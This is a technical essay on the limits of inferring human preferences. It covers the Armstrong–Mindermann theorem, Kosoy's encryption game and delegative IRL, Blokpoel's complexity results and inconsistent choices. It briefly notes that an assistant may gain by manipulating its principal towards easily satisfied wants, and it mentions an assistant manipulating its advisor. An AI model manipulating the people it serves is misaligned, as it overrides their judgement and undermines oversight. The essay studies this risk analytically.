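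Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't decide between explanations like these. They give the assistant everything it could learn by watching: the transition probabilities and the principal's complete policy $\pi$. Rewards run from −1 to 1. A planner $p$ is a function that takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy, so it contains all of the principal's skill, biases and bad habits. The pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with the principal if

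$$p(R) = \pi$$

The assistant must split the policy $\pi$ into the right planner and the right reward function. But every reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores its input and always returns $\pi$, so the behaviour rules out no reward function.

Three of the compatible pairs require no understanding of people:

- The principal is fully rational. The reward $R_\pi$ is 1 for whatever action $\pi$ takes and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
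- The principal is fully anti-rational. The reward is $-R_\pi$, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.
- The principal is indifferent. The reward is 0 everywhere, and the planner returns $\pi$ regardless.

Watching the principal in more environments doesn't eliminate any of these pairs, because each one agrees with $\pi$ in every situation the policy covers.

An assistant that acts without knowing the reward risks large regret, which is the loss compared with the best policy for the true reward. Suppose it must keep or delete a folder, and one option is worth 1 and the other −1. If it always keeps the folder, it may lose 2, the largest possible loss. Tossing a coin reduces the expected loss to 1, and no strategy has a lower expected loss in the worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that generalizes this result. By this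 theorem, whatever the assistant does, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest possible regret.

Manipulation creates the same ambiguity. Suppose an assistant shows the principal adverts until the principal buys tickets every week. They may have been rational all along and now want tickets, or the adverts may have overridden their judgement while their wants stayed the same. Both accounts fit the purchases. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an assistant that gives the first account even a small probability may gain by pushing the principal towards wants that are easy to satisfy.

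### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and usually prefer the simpler ones. To formalise this preference, Armstrong and Mindermann use Kolmogorov complexity, the length $K$ of the shortest program that produces an object. They show that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as any compatible pair can be. A program that produces a compatible pair needs only one more short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", to produce the policy. And a program that produces the policy needs only a few more symbols to produce the indifferent pair, which consists of the planner $p_\pi$ that always returns $\pi$ and a reward of 0. So for every compatible pair $(p, R)$,

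$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(\pi) + c_1 \le K(p, R) + c_1 + c_2$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants. The same argument works for the fully rational and fully anti-rational pairs. It requires a programming language that can express these steps briefly, because someone could always design a language in which the correct pair is a single symbol.

Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a reward from its opposite. Let $-p$ be the planner that does with $R$ what $p$ would do with $-R$. Then $(-p, -R)$ gives the same policy as $(p, R)$, and its program is about the same length, because searching for the lowest score takes about as many symbols as searching for the highest. So describing the principal as someone who wants Taxes and is mostly sensible is about as simple as describing them as someone who hates Taxes and reliably does the wrong thing.

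Counting running time as well as program length, to reflect the assistant's limited computing power, doesn't exclude the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann try two such measures, one of which adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. The indifferent pair still counts as simple because it takes hardly longer to run than the policy itself. The fully rational pair would be slower if its planner checked each available action against $\pi$, but a planner that can read the reward function's source code can recognise the pattern and run $\pi$ just once. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't help either, because each degenerate pair has one very simple part.

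The argument has a gap, however. If the sensible pair were the shortest way to produce the principal's policy $\pi$, the degenerate pairs would have to contain it and would be slightly longer. Occam's razor, which selects the shortest explanation, would then reject them. To rule this out, Armstrong and Mindermann need the sensible pair to be clearly longer than the policy, which they state as a conjecture.

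Their main reason is that a sensible pair contains a lot of detail about the principal's mistakes. It implies how much the principal loses by their own standards in every state, whereas the degenerate pairs imply either no mistakes or the worst possible one at every step. In one anchoring experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A sensible pair would have to specify how strong this effect is for each person and why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine.

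It is an open question whether complete knowledge of behaviour would imply these details. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. This is fairly good evidence that people bring their own assumptions when they call an action a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann also note that people have thought about rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule for separating preferences from mistakes, but this is weaker evidence because nobody has had a complete policy to work from.

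### Goal inference with unlimited computing power

Paul Christiano's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* argues informally for a similar conclusion. Christiano imagines an assistant with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The assistant must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version of the problem and considers it wide open.

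More accurate prediction doesn't help here, because the table already predicts that the principal will open Travel first. An assistant that relied on the table would open Travel first too, since a perfect model of someone's behaviour only allows the assistant to imitate them. To do better than the principal, the assistant needs to know which parts of the behaviour to drop. Christiano therefore regards the model of mistakes as the main part of the problem, and doubts that writing one down is any easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour. The assistant can't learn a model of mistakes by ordinary data fitting either, because two such models that predict the same actions fit the data equally well.

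Christiano does accept that the approach works in narrow domains, such as driving from one point to another, where people are roughly rational and a simple error model is roughly right. The driving example has held up well. Rawat and Rust describe a system for Google Maps that used a model with 360 million parameters to infer what travellers care about from 110 million trips, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Christiano contrasts driving with designing a city and running a company. Most people would call a bad route a mistake because it delays the driver, but it is much less clear what counts as a mistake in designing a city.

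### Assumptions that restore an answer

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the assistant needs normative assumptions. These are about what people want or what counts as a mistake, and the assistant can't derive them from observation. They think people must share such assumptions, since people often agree about who is being irrational. The drawbacks depend on which assumptions the assistant uses.

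The least demanding assumption is noisy rationality with a known $\beta$. It gives the wrong answer for the principal who always opens Travel first if that click is a habit. Under this assumption, with the numbers from the folder example, the probability that someone who wants only Taxes would open Travel first in all ten sessions is below one in a billion, so the assistant would conclude that the principal likes Travel.

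One can instead list the likely biases. Owain Evans and colleagues used Bayesian inference to estimate people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting. This method can recognise the listed biases but will misread behaviour caused by any others. Prior knowledge about the reward may not make up for not knowing how the person plans. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends its analysis to cases where something is already known about the true reward, and finds the conclusions largely unchanged.

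The assistant can also watch the principal in tasks where the reward is known. If someone hides a prize in Taxes and the principal still opens Travel first, the detour looks like a habit. Once the assistant has learned the planner this way, it can use the planner to infer the reward in other tasks. Economists have a related method, and Rawat and Rust note that known rewards help identify what people believe. The assistant has to assume that the principal cares about the prize and makes the same kinds of mistakes when no prize is involved.

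The assistant could also examine how the principal makes decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely hand could beat. Bob bets confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites but produce the same action. If Alice is running a program, the assistant could learn from its code whether she calculated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when she expects to win or to lose.

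That only works if the variable called "probability of winning" represents that probability, and human brains don't have labelled variables. In an exchange with Stuart Armstrong, Steven Byrnes guessed that even a perfect model of the brain wouldn't help without a function that takes a snapshot of it and returns the person's beliefs, preferences and biases.

Asking the principal does not by itself resolve the ambiguity, because an answer is also behaviour, and the indifferent pair predicts "I meant to click on Finance" as well as it predicts the clicks. To learn from the answer, the assistant has to assume that the principal's statements about their own wants are usually true. Most people make this modest assumption every day, although people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

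Few researchers seem to have hoped to do without assumptions. A commenter on *IRL in general environments* complains about repeatedly having to explain that the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, is not even investigating a plan to run IRL and obtain "the one true utility function".

### One bit behind encryption

Vanessa Kosoy's *IRL is hard* describes a game in which the principal's behaviour is enough to identify what the principal wants, and the only obstacle is computing time. The principal and the environment both run in polynomial time, unlike in hard planning problems.

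The principal, whom Kosoy calls the Teacher, wants one of two things, represented by a bit $\alpha$. The assistant, or Student, initially considers the two equally likely. It watches a polynomial number of episodes without seeing the rewards, and then has to take the principal's place.

The game relies on public-key encryption. Anyone with the public key $b$ can encrypt a message $x$ as $e(x, b)$, but nobody knows a fast way to recover $x$ without the matching private key. Messages are strings of $n$ bits. The product $t \cdot x$ of two strings is 1 if the number of positions where both have a 1 is odd, and 0 if it is even. For example, 110 and 101 share a single 1, so their product is 1. Each episode has six steps:

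1. The Gamemaster, a program that plays the part of the environment and knows $\alpha$, creates two key pairs and posts both public keys.
2. An Adversary, who wants the principal to do badly, privately sends the Gamemaster guesses about what the principal will do.
3. The principal chooses two random messages, $x_1$ and $x_2$, encrypts each with its own key, and posts the encrypted versions $y_1$ and $y_2$.
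4. The Gamemaster decrypts both and tosses a coin that nobody else can see. It then posts two random strings, $t_1$ and $t_2$, chosen to satisfy a condition. On heads, the products $t_1 \cdot x_1$ and $t_2 \cdot x_2$ must differ. On tails, both must equal $1 - \alpha$.
5. The principal discloses one of the messages, along with its number $i$. They choose the one whose product is $\alpha$ if there is one, and otherwise choose at random.
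6. The Gamemaster posts the Adversary's guesses.

The main part of the principal's reward is

$$r_1 = \mathbf{1}\{e(x, b_i) = y_i\} \cdot \left(1 + \mathbf{1}\{t_i \cdot x = \alpha\}\right)$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The principal therefore earns 1 for disclosing a message that matches its encrypted version, and 1 more if its product is $\alpha$. This comes to 2 on heads and 1 on tails. There are also two penalties of 1. The principal pays one if the Adversary correctly predicted a certain feature of the encrypted messages, and the other if the disclosed product is not $\alpha$ and the Adversary guessed which message they would disclose.

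The possible outcomes are:

| $\alpha$ | Coin | Product of the disclosed message | Product of the other message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | heads | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | tails | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | heads | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | tails | 0 | 0 |

The assistant can calculate the disclosed product, but that product is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever $\alpha$ is. The other product is always $1 - \alpha$. One episode contains enough information to identify what the principal wants, because the public key and the encrypted version together determine the undisclosed message, and the assistant has already seen the string to multiply it by. But finding that message by trial and error can take $2^n$ attempts.

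If the encryption is secure, no polynomial-time assistant can find even a partial solution. Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved in 1989 that anyone who can guess such a product noticeably better than chance can also recover the whole message, which secure encryption prevents. Watching more episodes doesn't help, because each one uses new keys and a new coin toss.

If the Adversary guesses at random, a principal who knows $\alpha$ averages 0.75 per episode after penalties. Someone who encrypts two messages properly but discloses one at random averages 0.375. No polynomial-time assistant can do noticeably better than 0.375 in its first episode in control, even after watching for a long time.

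Secure public-key encryption is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. If P = NP, anyone could decrypt quickly, but P ≠ NP might hold even if all such encryption were insecure. The refutation of ETH doesn't affect the argument. One-way functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, but have no private key. Kosoy adds that if they exist but secure public-key encryption doesn't, a similar result holds with an environment that takes a lot of computation.

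### Does a hostile example matter?

In the comments on the post, one reader wanted to remove the Adversary, since it is no surprise that a hostile environment can prevent learning. Kosoy suggested ignoring it on a first reading and looking only at $r_1$. The Adversary is there to make the principal's best strategy unique, which it does by punishing predictable habits. Without it, a principal might always disclose the first message when neither message has the right product. The assistant could then infer heads whenever the principal disclosed the second message, and the disclosed product would be $\alpha$.

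The same commenter pointed out that the principal could give up one episode's reward to tell the assistant what $\alpha$ is, for instance through the number of the disclosed message. Against an Adversary that guesses at random, this lowers the reward by 0.375 on average, a small loss if the assistant is going to play for years. Kosoy accepts in the post that a principal with a long enough horizon would give up reward to send such a signal. But the principal would have to observe the assistant and adapt to it, which Kosoy considers too demanding for fallible people. In the comments, Kosoy adds that people can't state their preferences formally, which was the reason for inferring them from behaviour. The principal in the game doesn't have that difficulty, because it knows exactly which bit to send.

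Another objection was that computational complexity only stops people in practice when someone has deliberately made a problem hard, as in cryptography. Satisfiability is NP-hard, but SAT solvers are still very useful, and people with a travelling salesman problem are content with a good approximate route. Moshe Vardi, writing as editor-in-chief of *Communications of the ACM*, likewise sees a growing gap between complexity theory and what is tractable in practice. He also said that, if forced to bet, he would expect more progress on faster algorithms than on proofs that none exist, and the refutation of ETH fits that expectation.

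Kosoy replied that complexity holds people back all the time, and that a fast method for every instance of satisfiability would automate engineering design and mathematical proof, and solve protein folding. But AI systems now predict protein structures well and prove major theorems, though nobody has found such a method, so worst-case hardness was apparently not the main obstacle to either.

Kosoy's other answers are stronger. Even a good approximation of values may not be good enough if small errors can be catastrophic, and some NP-hard problems are hard even to approximate. Impagliazzo and Levin showed that if cryptography is possible, some NP-complete problems are hard on average for instances drawn almost uniformly, so hard instances need not be rare or contrived. Anyone who considers the game unrealistic should be able to define a natural class of environments that excludes it but still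 includes other agents about as capable as the assistant, and nobody in the discussion proposed one.

Kosoy guesses that in a typical environment, IRL can extract some of the important information about what the principal wants, but not all of it. Both this guess and the commenters' view that hard cases hardly ever arise are intuitions. But the game does prove that if public-key encryption is secure, no polynomial-time method can guarantee good performance in every polynomial-time environment. Kosoy's stated aim was to find out which guarantees are impossible in order to look for others.

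### Taking turns

Kosoy instead proposes a guarantee under which the assistant can decide, at any moment, whether it or the principal is in control. When the assistant plays an episode of the game itself, it chooses both messages, so it can calculate both products. If the coin lands on tails, the products are equal and reveal $\alpha$ immediately. The Gamemaster can prevent this by using heads whenever the assistant is playing, but only if it can tell who is playing. If the Gamemaster can't tell, the assistant should need about two episodes to learn what it couldn't learn from any feasible amount of watching.

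For general environments, Kosoy sketches an assistant that switches at random between four modes: acting like a principal with $\alpha = 0$, acting like one with $\alpha = 1$, handing control to the principal, and doing what currently seems best. It learns by comparing how the environment responds in the first three. In the fourth, it can do better than the principal, unlike an imitator. Real environments can often respond differently depending on who is acting, but Kosoy suggests that some arrangements come close to avoiding this, such as a Twitter account that either the person or the AI might be using.

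Kosoy developed the idea in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where the assistant can hand any single action to an advisor who knows both the environment and the reward. Delegating also protects against traps, which are actions that do permanent damage, because the assistant can leave risky choices to the advisor. Kosoy proves that the assistant obtains nearly all of the achievable value as its planning horizon grows, if the true situation is among the hypotheses it considers. The advisor can make mistakes but must be reliable enough.

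A comment under the post explains how reliable the advisor must be. Let $t$ be the planning horizon in steps and $\beta$ the advisor's reliability. The assistant delegates whenever its expected loss from acting alone exceeds about $t^{-1/x}/\beta$, where $x$ is a constant to be chosen. Over $t$ steps, the loss from acting alone is then at most about $t^{(x-1)/x}/\beta$. The assistant delegates at most about $t^{2/x}$ times, and each time loses about $1/\beta$ to the advisor's mistakes. Setting $x = 3$ makes both totals about $t^{2/3}/\beta$, which shrinks to zero only if $\beta$ grows faster than $t^{2/3}$. Ignoring constant factors, an assistant with a horizon of a million steps would delegate at most about 10,000 times, or in 1% of steps.

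Kosoy calls the assumptions about the advisor unrealistically strong. In the basic theorem, the advisor in effect knows the true environment. An extension covers advisors who only have beliefs about it, and the assistant then does about as well as those beliefs allow. The proof also allows for states where the advisor is no longer trustworthy, for instance because the assistant has manipulated the advisor, but it requires the advisor to avoid these states as if they were the worst possible outcome.

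A later paper by Kosoy, announced in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post *New paper* (2019), bounds the regret of an agent that occasionally delegates. Most earlier bounds for reinforcement learning assumed either that the environment has no traps or that the agent can keep restarting, and this one needs neither assumption. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* leaves limits on the assistant's computing time for later work, so its theorem doesn't supply the polynomial-time assistant that Kosoy had hoped for after *IRL is hard*.

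## Why does inference become intractable when a person pursues several goals at once?

Kosoy's game is hard because it hides what the principal wants behind encryption. Ordinary behaviour can be hard to interpret even without encryption, because people often do one thing for several reasons. *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable* (Blokpoel, 2010) gives the example of a mother who hears her son's stomach rumble and watches him go to the kitchen. He finds a sour apple, rejects it, and keeps searching until he finds a candy bar. She concludes that he was hungry and wanted something sweet. But he might also have wanted to see how many bars were left, to bring one back for her, or to pretend he hadn't heard her ask him to clean his room. If each of these five wants can be present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations, and with 30 wants there are about a billion.

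### One goal at a time

Bayesian inverse planning is a model of how people make such inferences, proposed by Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. An observer assumes that the person plans roughly rationally, works out how likely each action would be under each goal, and uses Bayes' rule to get from the actions back to the goals:

$$P(\text{goals} \mid \text{actions}, \text{states}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goals}, \text{states})\; P(\text{goals})$$

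The assistant in the folder tree made the same calculation when a click on Finance raised the probability of Taxes to 0.88. Baker and colleagues tested the model against the judgments of people who watched a figure move through a maze and said which of three marked places it was heading for. The figure chose with noisy rationality whether to stay put or step in one of eight directions, with a penalty proportional to the length of the step. In one maze, both the people's judgments and the model's favoured place B early on, then A once more of the path was visible.

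Baker and colleagues compared three versions of the model. In the first, the figure has a single goal throughout. In the second, the goal can change at any step, as when someone looks through the fridge to plan dinner, then puts on a coat and goes out to eat. In the third, subgoals serve a larger goal, as when someone fetches a bowl and a spoon to cook.

Each version is a Bayesian network, which consists of variables, arrows from each variable to those it directly affects, and a table of probabilities for each variable. Here the variables are the states, actions and goals. An action depends on the current state and goal, and the next state depends on the current state and action. The observer sees the states and actions and looks for the most probable values of the goals.

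Shimony proved in 1994 that finding the most probable explanation is NP-hard for Bayesian networks in general, but the three maze models are tractable because their networks have small treewidth. Kwisthout (2011), in *Most Probable Explanations In Bayesian Networks*, describes treewidth as a measure of how local the dependencies are. It is low if the variables fit into a tree of small, overlapping groups, where any two variables that depend directly on each other share a group. An algorithm can then work through one group at a time. Its running time grows exponentially with the treewidth but only polynomially with the number of groups.

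Suppose the figure takes 20 steps and can switch between three goals at every step. There are $3^{20}$ possible sequences of goals, about 3.5 billion. But to find the best sequence that ends in a given goal, the observer only needs the best sequence ending in each of the three goals one step earlier. That takes nine comparisons at each of the 19 steps after the first, or 171 in total.

The groups contain four variables in the single-goal model (the current state, the next state, the action and the goal), five if the goal can change, and six if there are subgoals. In supplementary material for a paper with the same title as the thesis, Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues give 4, 5 and 6 as bounds on the treewidth. The usual definition of treewidth subtracts one from the size of the largest group, which makes the bounds 3, 4 and 5. The bounds don't depend on how long the observer watches.

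### A person built from a formula

None of these models represents a person pursuing several independent goals at once. Treating every combination of goals as a single goal would require a variable with about a billion values for 30 goals that can each be present or absent. Blokpoel instead gives each goal its own variable and lets an action depend on several of them, which makes the inference problem NP-hard.

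The proof is a reduction from 3-SAT that works much like the folder puzzle. Each variable in the formula becomes a goal, which the person either has or lacks. Each clause becomes an action, which the person takes exactly when their goals satisfy the clause. The state records whether they have taken every action so far. The observer sees that the person took every action and has to work out their goals.

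Blokpoel's example is the formula

$$(G_1 \lor \lnot G_2 \lor \lnot G_3) \land (G_3 \lor G_4 \lor \lnot G_5)$$

In one example, a person has five possible goals and takes two actions. They take the first action if they have goal 1, or lack goal 2, or lack goal 3, so seeing it rules out only the combinations in which they lack goal 1 but have goals 2 and 3. Seeing the second action rules out the combinations in which they lack goals 3 and 4 but have goal 5.

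If all 32 combinations are equally likely at the start, each action eliminates four of them. No combination is eliminated by both actions, since it would have to both include and lack goal 3, so 24 remain. It is easy to find one of these, such as having all five goals, but with hundreds of goals and clauses, very few combinations may remain, or none. Any remaining combination is a setting of the variables that satisfies the formula, so a fast method for finding the most probable goals would also solve 3-SAT.

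This hardness comes from finding one combination of goals that explains all the actions together, not from planning. Inverse reinforcement learning can be hard because the assistant has to solve the principal's own planning problem, but here the network already contains the probability of each action under the relevant goals. In the reduction, each of these probability tables is short because each action depends on only three goals.

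Goals that were independent beforehand become linked once the observer sees an action that depends on several of them. After the first action in the example, a person who has goals 2 and 3 must also have goal 1. If many actions depend on different, overlapping sets of goals, these links can connect all the goals so densely that they no longer divide into small groups. The graph of links then has high treewidth, and inference loses the advantage it had in the simple models.

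### Which limits make it easier

People usually understand each other quickly, so Blokpoel looked for features of everyday situations that would make the problem tractable. The 2010 analysis assumed that each variable has a bounded number of values. *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference* (Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues, 2013) extended that analysis, and *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable* (Zeppi and Blokpoel, 2017) lists the combinations of limits that the extended analysis covers. In the table, $p$ is the probability of the best explanation, so $1-p$ is small when that explanation is very probable.

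| What stays small | Fixed-parameter tractable? |
|---|---|
| Number of observed actions, options per action and values per goal | No |
| Number of observed actions, options per action and number of goals | No |
| Number of goals and values per goal | Yes |
| $1-p$ and values per goal | Yes |
| $1-p$ alone | Unknown |

Limiting the number of values doesn't help by itself, because the reduction uses only variables with two values. Limiting the number of observations doesn't help either. Blokpoel argues that a single action could encode the whole formula if it depended on every goal. This argument has a gap, because a full table for that action would have a row for every combination of goals and would take exponential time to read. One can close the gap by adding an intermediate goal for each clause, which the person has only if that clause and all the earlier ones hold. The single observed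 action then depends only on the last intermediate goal, and every table stays short.

A longer record of a person's actions doesn't make inference tractable. Blokpoel shows this by padding the record with actions that are equally likely whatever the person's goals are. An assistant that has seen too few clicks can wait for more, but more clicks don't guarantee that it can quickly compute which goals explain them.

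Inference can be hard even with few goals if each goal can take many values. Suppose a principal is planning a dinner for $k$ guests, and each goal is the choice of one guest from $n$ people. For each pair of guests, the assistant observes an action that the principal takes only if those two are friends. To explain all the actions, the assistant has to find $k$ people who are all friends with one another. This is the clique problem, so this hardness result depends on the conjecture that clique is not fixed-parameter tractable, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

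If the number of goals and the number of values per goal are both small, the assistant can try every combination. With $k$ goals and $g$ values per goal there are $g^k$ combinations, and calculating the probability of each takes one pass through the record. Ten goals that are each either present or absent therefore require 1024 passes. This argument is more direct than the 2010 proof, which assumed without proof that only the number of goals increases the treewidth. It also shows why the later analysis had to include the number of values per goal. The thesis states that inference is tractable when the number of goals is small, however many values each goal has, but the dinner example contradicts this if the clique conjecture is true.

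Every positive result in the table requires that each goal have only a few possible values, which may be the least realistic condition for an assistant. A principal who opens a blank document could be about to write almost anything. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) addresses settings like this, where the set of possible goals is large or even infinite. Zeppi and Blokpoel asked whether shared customs could make people's goals easier to infer, and found no known custom that limits the number of values per goal.

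### When one explanation is very probable

In Blokpoel's kitchen example, the mother assigns a probability of 0.6 to the explanation that her son is a little hungry and wants something sweet. The next best explanation, that he is very hungry and doesn't care about sweetness, gets 0.3. Blokpoel concludes that inference is fast when the leading explanation is this much more probable than the alternatives.

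A simple search shows why a high probability can help. The assistant builds explanations one variable at a time and drops any partial explanation whose probability falls below a threshold $q$. The partial explanations at each stage are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to at most 1 and at most $1/q$ of them can survive, which is two when $q = 0.5$. Before dropping any, the assistant has to extend each survivor with every value of the next variable, so the amount of work also depends on how many values each variable can take.

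This search tracks the joint probability of the goals and the observed actions. Kwisthout also defines the problem using this probability, and notes that it equals the probability of the goals given the actions, multiplied by the probability of the actions. The same explanation maximises both the joint probability and the probability of the goals given the actions, but the two can differ enormously in size.

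The difference matters because the record can settle what the person wants and still leave the assistant no fast way to work it out. In the puzzle with 300 files, exactly one list of wanted files fits the record, so that list has probability 1 given the record. But if all lists were equally likely beforehand, its joint probability with the record is at most $2^{-300}$, which is too small to give the search a useful threshold. A cleverer search is unlikely to avoid this problem, because Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani proved in 1986 that a fast method for formulas with exactly one solution would give a fast randomized method for every problem in NP. So the probability of 0.6 in the kitchen example doesn't guarantee a quick inference, because it already takes the son's behaviour into account.

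The guarantee covers a principal whose goals were likely from the start and who does what those goals make likely, such as someone who opens the same tax folder every Monday. But it weakens as the record of clicks gets longer, even if the clicks leave no real doubt about the goals. If the best explanation gives each click a probability of 0.88, its joint probability with 50 clicks is at most 0.0017. With 200 clicks it is below $10^{-11}$, so the search might have to keep more than 100 billion partial explanations.

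If the principal's intent is ambiguous, the joint probability is also low, because it can't exceed the probability of the goals given the actions. The proofs then guarantee speed only if there are few goals and few values per goal. Some ambiguous cases are still easy, such as the two-clause example, where 24 combinations tie for the best explanation and any one of them will do. But an assistant can't assume it will always be able to list and compare the main interpretations of an ambiguous request, because finding even one that fits can be hard.

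Blokpoel derives the testable prediction that people should be slow or inaccurate at inferring the goals of someone who pursues many at once when no combination of goals stands out. If people are quick and accurate, either inverse planning is the wrong model of how they infer goals, or some other regularity in everyday life makes the problem easy. People might also settle for an explanation that is good enough, but Kwisthout points out that finding one is also NP-hard for any reasonable definition of "good enough".

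### Beliefs about beliefs

The models so far assume that the person knows the state of the world. Suppose a principal is looking for a tax form in Finance and doesn't know that a colleague has moved it to Travel. An assistant that assumes the principal knows about the move will conclude that the principal wants something else in Finance. Psychologists test whether children understand such mistakes with a story about Sally, who puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child has to say where Sally thinks the marble is.

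*Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik, 2018) studies how hard it is to answer such questions in general. Dynamic epistemic logic represents beliefs with a set of possible worlds and, for each person, a record of which worlds they consider possible. A person believes a statement if it is true in all of those worlds. An event can have several versions, because people may disagree about what happened. To update beliefs after an event, the logic pairs each world with every version of the event that could have happened in it.

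Sally's story starts with one world, in which the marble is in the basket. The event has two versions, one in which Anne moves the marble and one in which nothing happens, so the update produces two worlds. The marble is really in the box, but Sally thinks the only possible world is the one where it is still in the basket.

Van de Pol and colleagues prove that deciding whether a statement is true after a list of events, given the starting situation, is PSPACE-complete. Their reduction starts from formulas of the form "there is an $x_1$ such that for every $x_2$…". Each event doubles the number of settings that the worlds represent, so $m$ events cover all $2^m$ settings of $m$ variables. A statement about beliefs then expresses the formula, with "person 1 considers it possible that" replacing "there is an $x_1$ such that" and "person 2 believes that" replacing "for every $x_2$".

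This proof uses one level of nested belief for each variable, as in "she thinks that he thinks that she knows". People find such statements difficult, and several studies found a marked drop in performance from the fourth level. But van de Pol and colleagues show that limiting the depth of nesting doesn't make the problem tractable. It remains NP-hard when only one person's beliefs matter, each event has a small fixed number of versions, and the question has a fixed length and depth. In their proof, one series of events creates a world for every setting of a formula's variables, and another series checks the clauses one by one.

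The problem does become tractable if both the number of events and the number of versions of each event are small. With $e$ versions per event, each event multiplies the number of worlds by at most $e$, so $u$ events multiply it by at most $e^u$. If a colleague may or may not have moved a file on three occasions while the principal was away, the assistant has to consider up to eight worlds. After thirty such occasions there could be a billion, even if the assistant only needs to work out where the principal thinks one form is. The logic has no variables for goals, so an assistant that also has to infer what the principal wants may need to search the combinations of goals too.

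## What if the person's choices are inconsistent?

An assistant can quickly check whether a principal's choices fit a single ranking of the options. Suppose each observation consists of a menu and the one option the principal chose from it. The assistant draws an arrow from that option to every other option on the menu. It then builds the ranking from the top down, repeatedly adding an option that no arrow points to and removing that option and its arrows. If the assistant ranks every option this way, the ranking explains every choice. If at some point every remaining option has an arrow pointing to it, the arrows contain a cycle, and no ranking can explain all the choices.

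Cycles can have any length. Suppose the principal picks Taxes over Invoices, Invoices over Tickets, and Tickets over Taxes. No two of these choices contradict each other, but all three together do. Apesteguia and Ballester (2007) state in *On the Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior* that checking pairs of choices for contradictions is enough for any collection of menus, but this example shows that it isn't. Checking pairs is enough if the assistant has seen the principal choose from every possible menu. The ranking is then easy to read off: the principal's pick from the full menu comes first, their pick from everything else comes second, and so on.

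Experiments since the 1960s have found cycles like this in real choices. To learn from such a record, an assistant needs an explanation for the inconsistency, and the simplest is that the principal made a few mistakes.

### A few mistakes

On this account, the assistant has to find the fewest choices to discard so that one ranking fits the rest. Economists call the number of choices that remain the Houtman–Maks index. In the cycle of Taxes, Invoices and Tickets, discarding any one choice is enough, but each of the three options puts a different file first. The assistant can't work out which choice was the mistake from these choices alone, however much it computes, but it might be able to if it saw the principal make the same choices again.

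Longer records also create a computing problem. If every menu has two options, each choice is an arrow, and the assistant has to remove as few arrows as possible to break every cycle. Richard Karp proved in 1972 that the yes-or-no version of this problem is NP-complete. Keeping half of the choices is easy, because any ranking or its reverse agrees with at least half of them. Venkatesan Guruswami and colleagues showed in 2008 that if the unique games conjecture is true, it is NP-hard to find a ranking that fits 51% of the choices, even when some ranking fits 99%. OpenAI's proof of the conjecture makes the 2008 result unconditional, apart from the usual assumption that P ≠ NP.

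*Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests*, by Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, proves that when the choices are purchases, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to keep even half, or any other fixed fraction, of the largest consistent set, unless P = NP. The proof takes the problem of finding the largest group of people in which no two are friends and turns it into a problem about purchases. Each person becomes a shopping trip on which the principal spends the whole budget on a good named after that person. On that trip, goods named after the person's friends are almost free, and all other goods cost twice the budget. If Ann and Bob are friends, the principal bought Ann's good when Bob's was cheaper and Bob's good when Ann's was cheaper, so the assistant must discard one of the two trips. If they aren't friends, the trips don't conflict, because on each trip the principal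 couldn't afford the other person's good.

The computation is easier when the principal rarely makes mistakes. Jianer Chen and colleagues proved in 2008 that finding $k$ items whose removal breaks all cycles is fixed-parameter tractable, with a running time of about $4^k \cdot k!$ times a polynomial in the length of the record. The factor $4^k \cdot k!$ is about 120,000 for 5 mistakes but about $10^{21}$ for 15. The computation is also easier if the assistant has seen one choice between every pair of options. Finding the minimum number of mistakes is still NP-hard in that case, but Claire Kenyon-Mathieu and Warren Schudy showed in 2007 that polynomial-time methods can get as close to it as one likes.

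Another approach is to measure inconsistency differently. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* considers two methods. One makes the fewest edits to the arrows. The other, a Hodge decomposition, gives each option a score so that differences in score match the choices as closely as possible. These scores are quick to compute, but they are all equal in the three-file cycle, so the assistant can't use them to decide which file to open.

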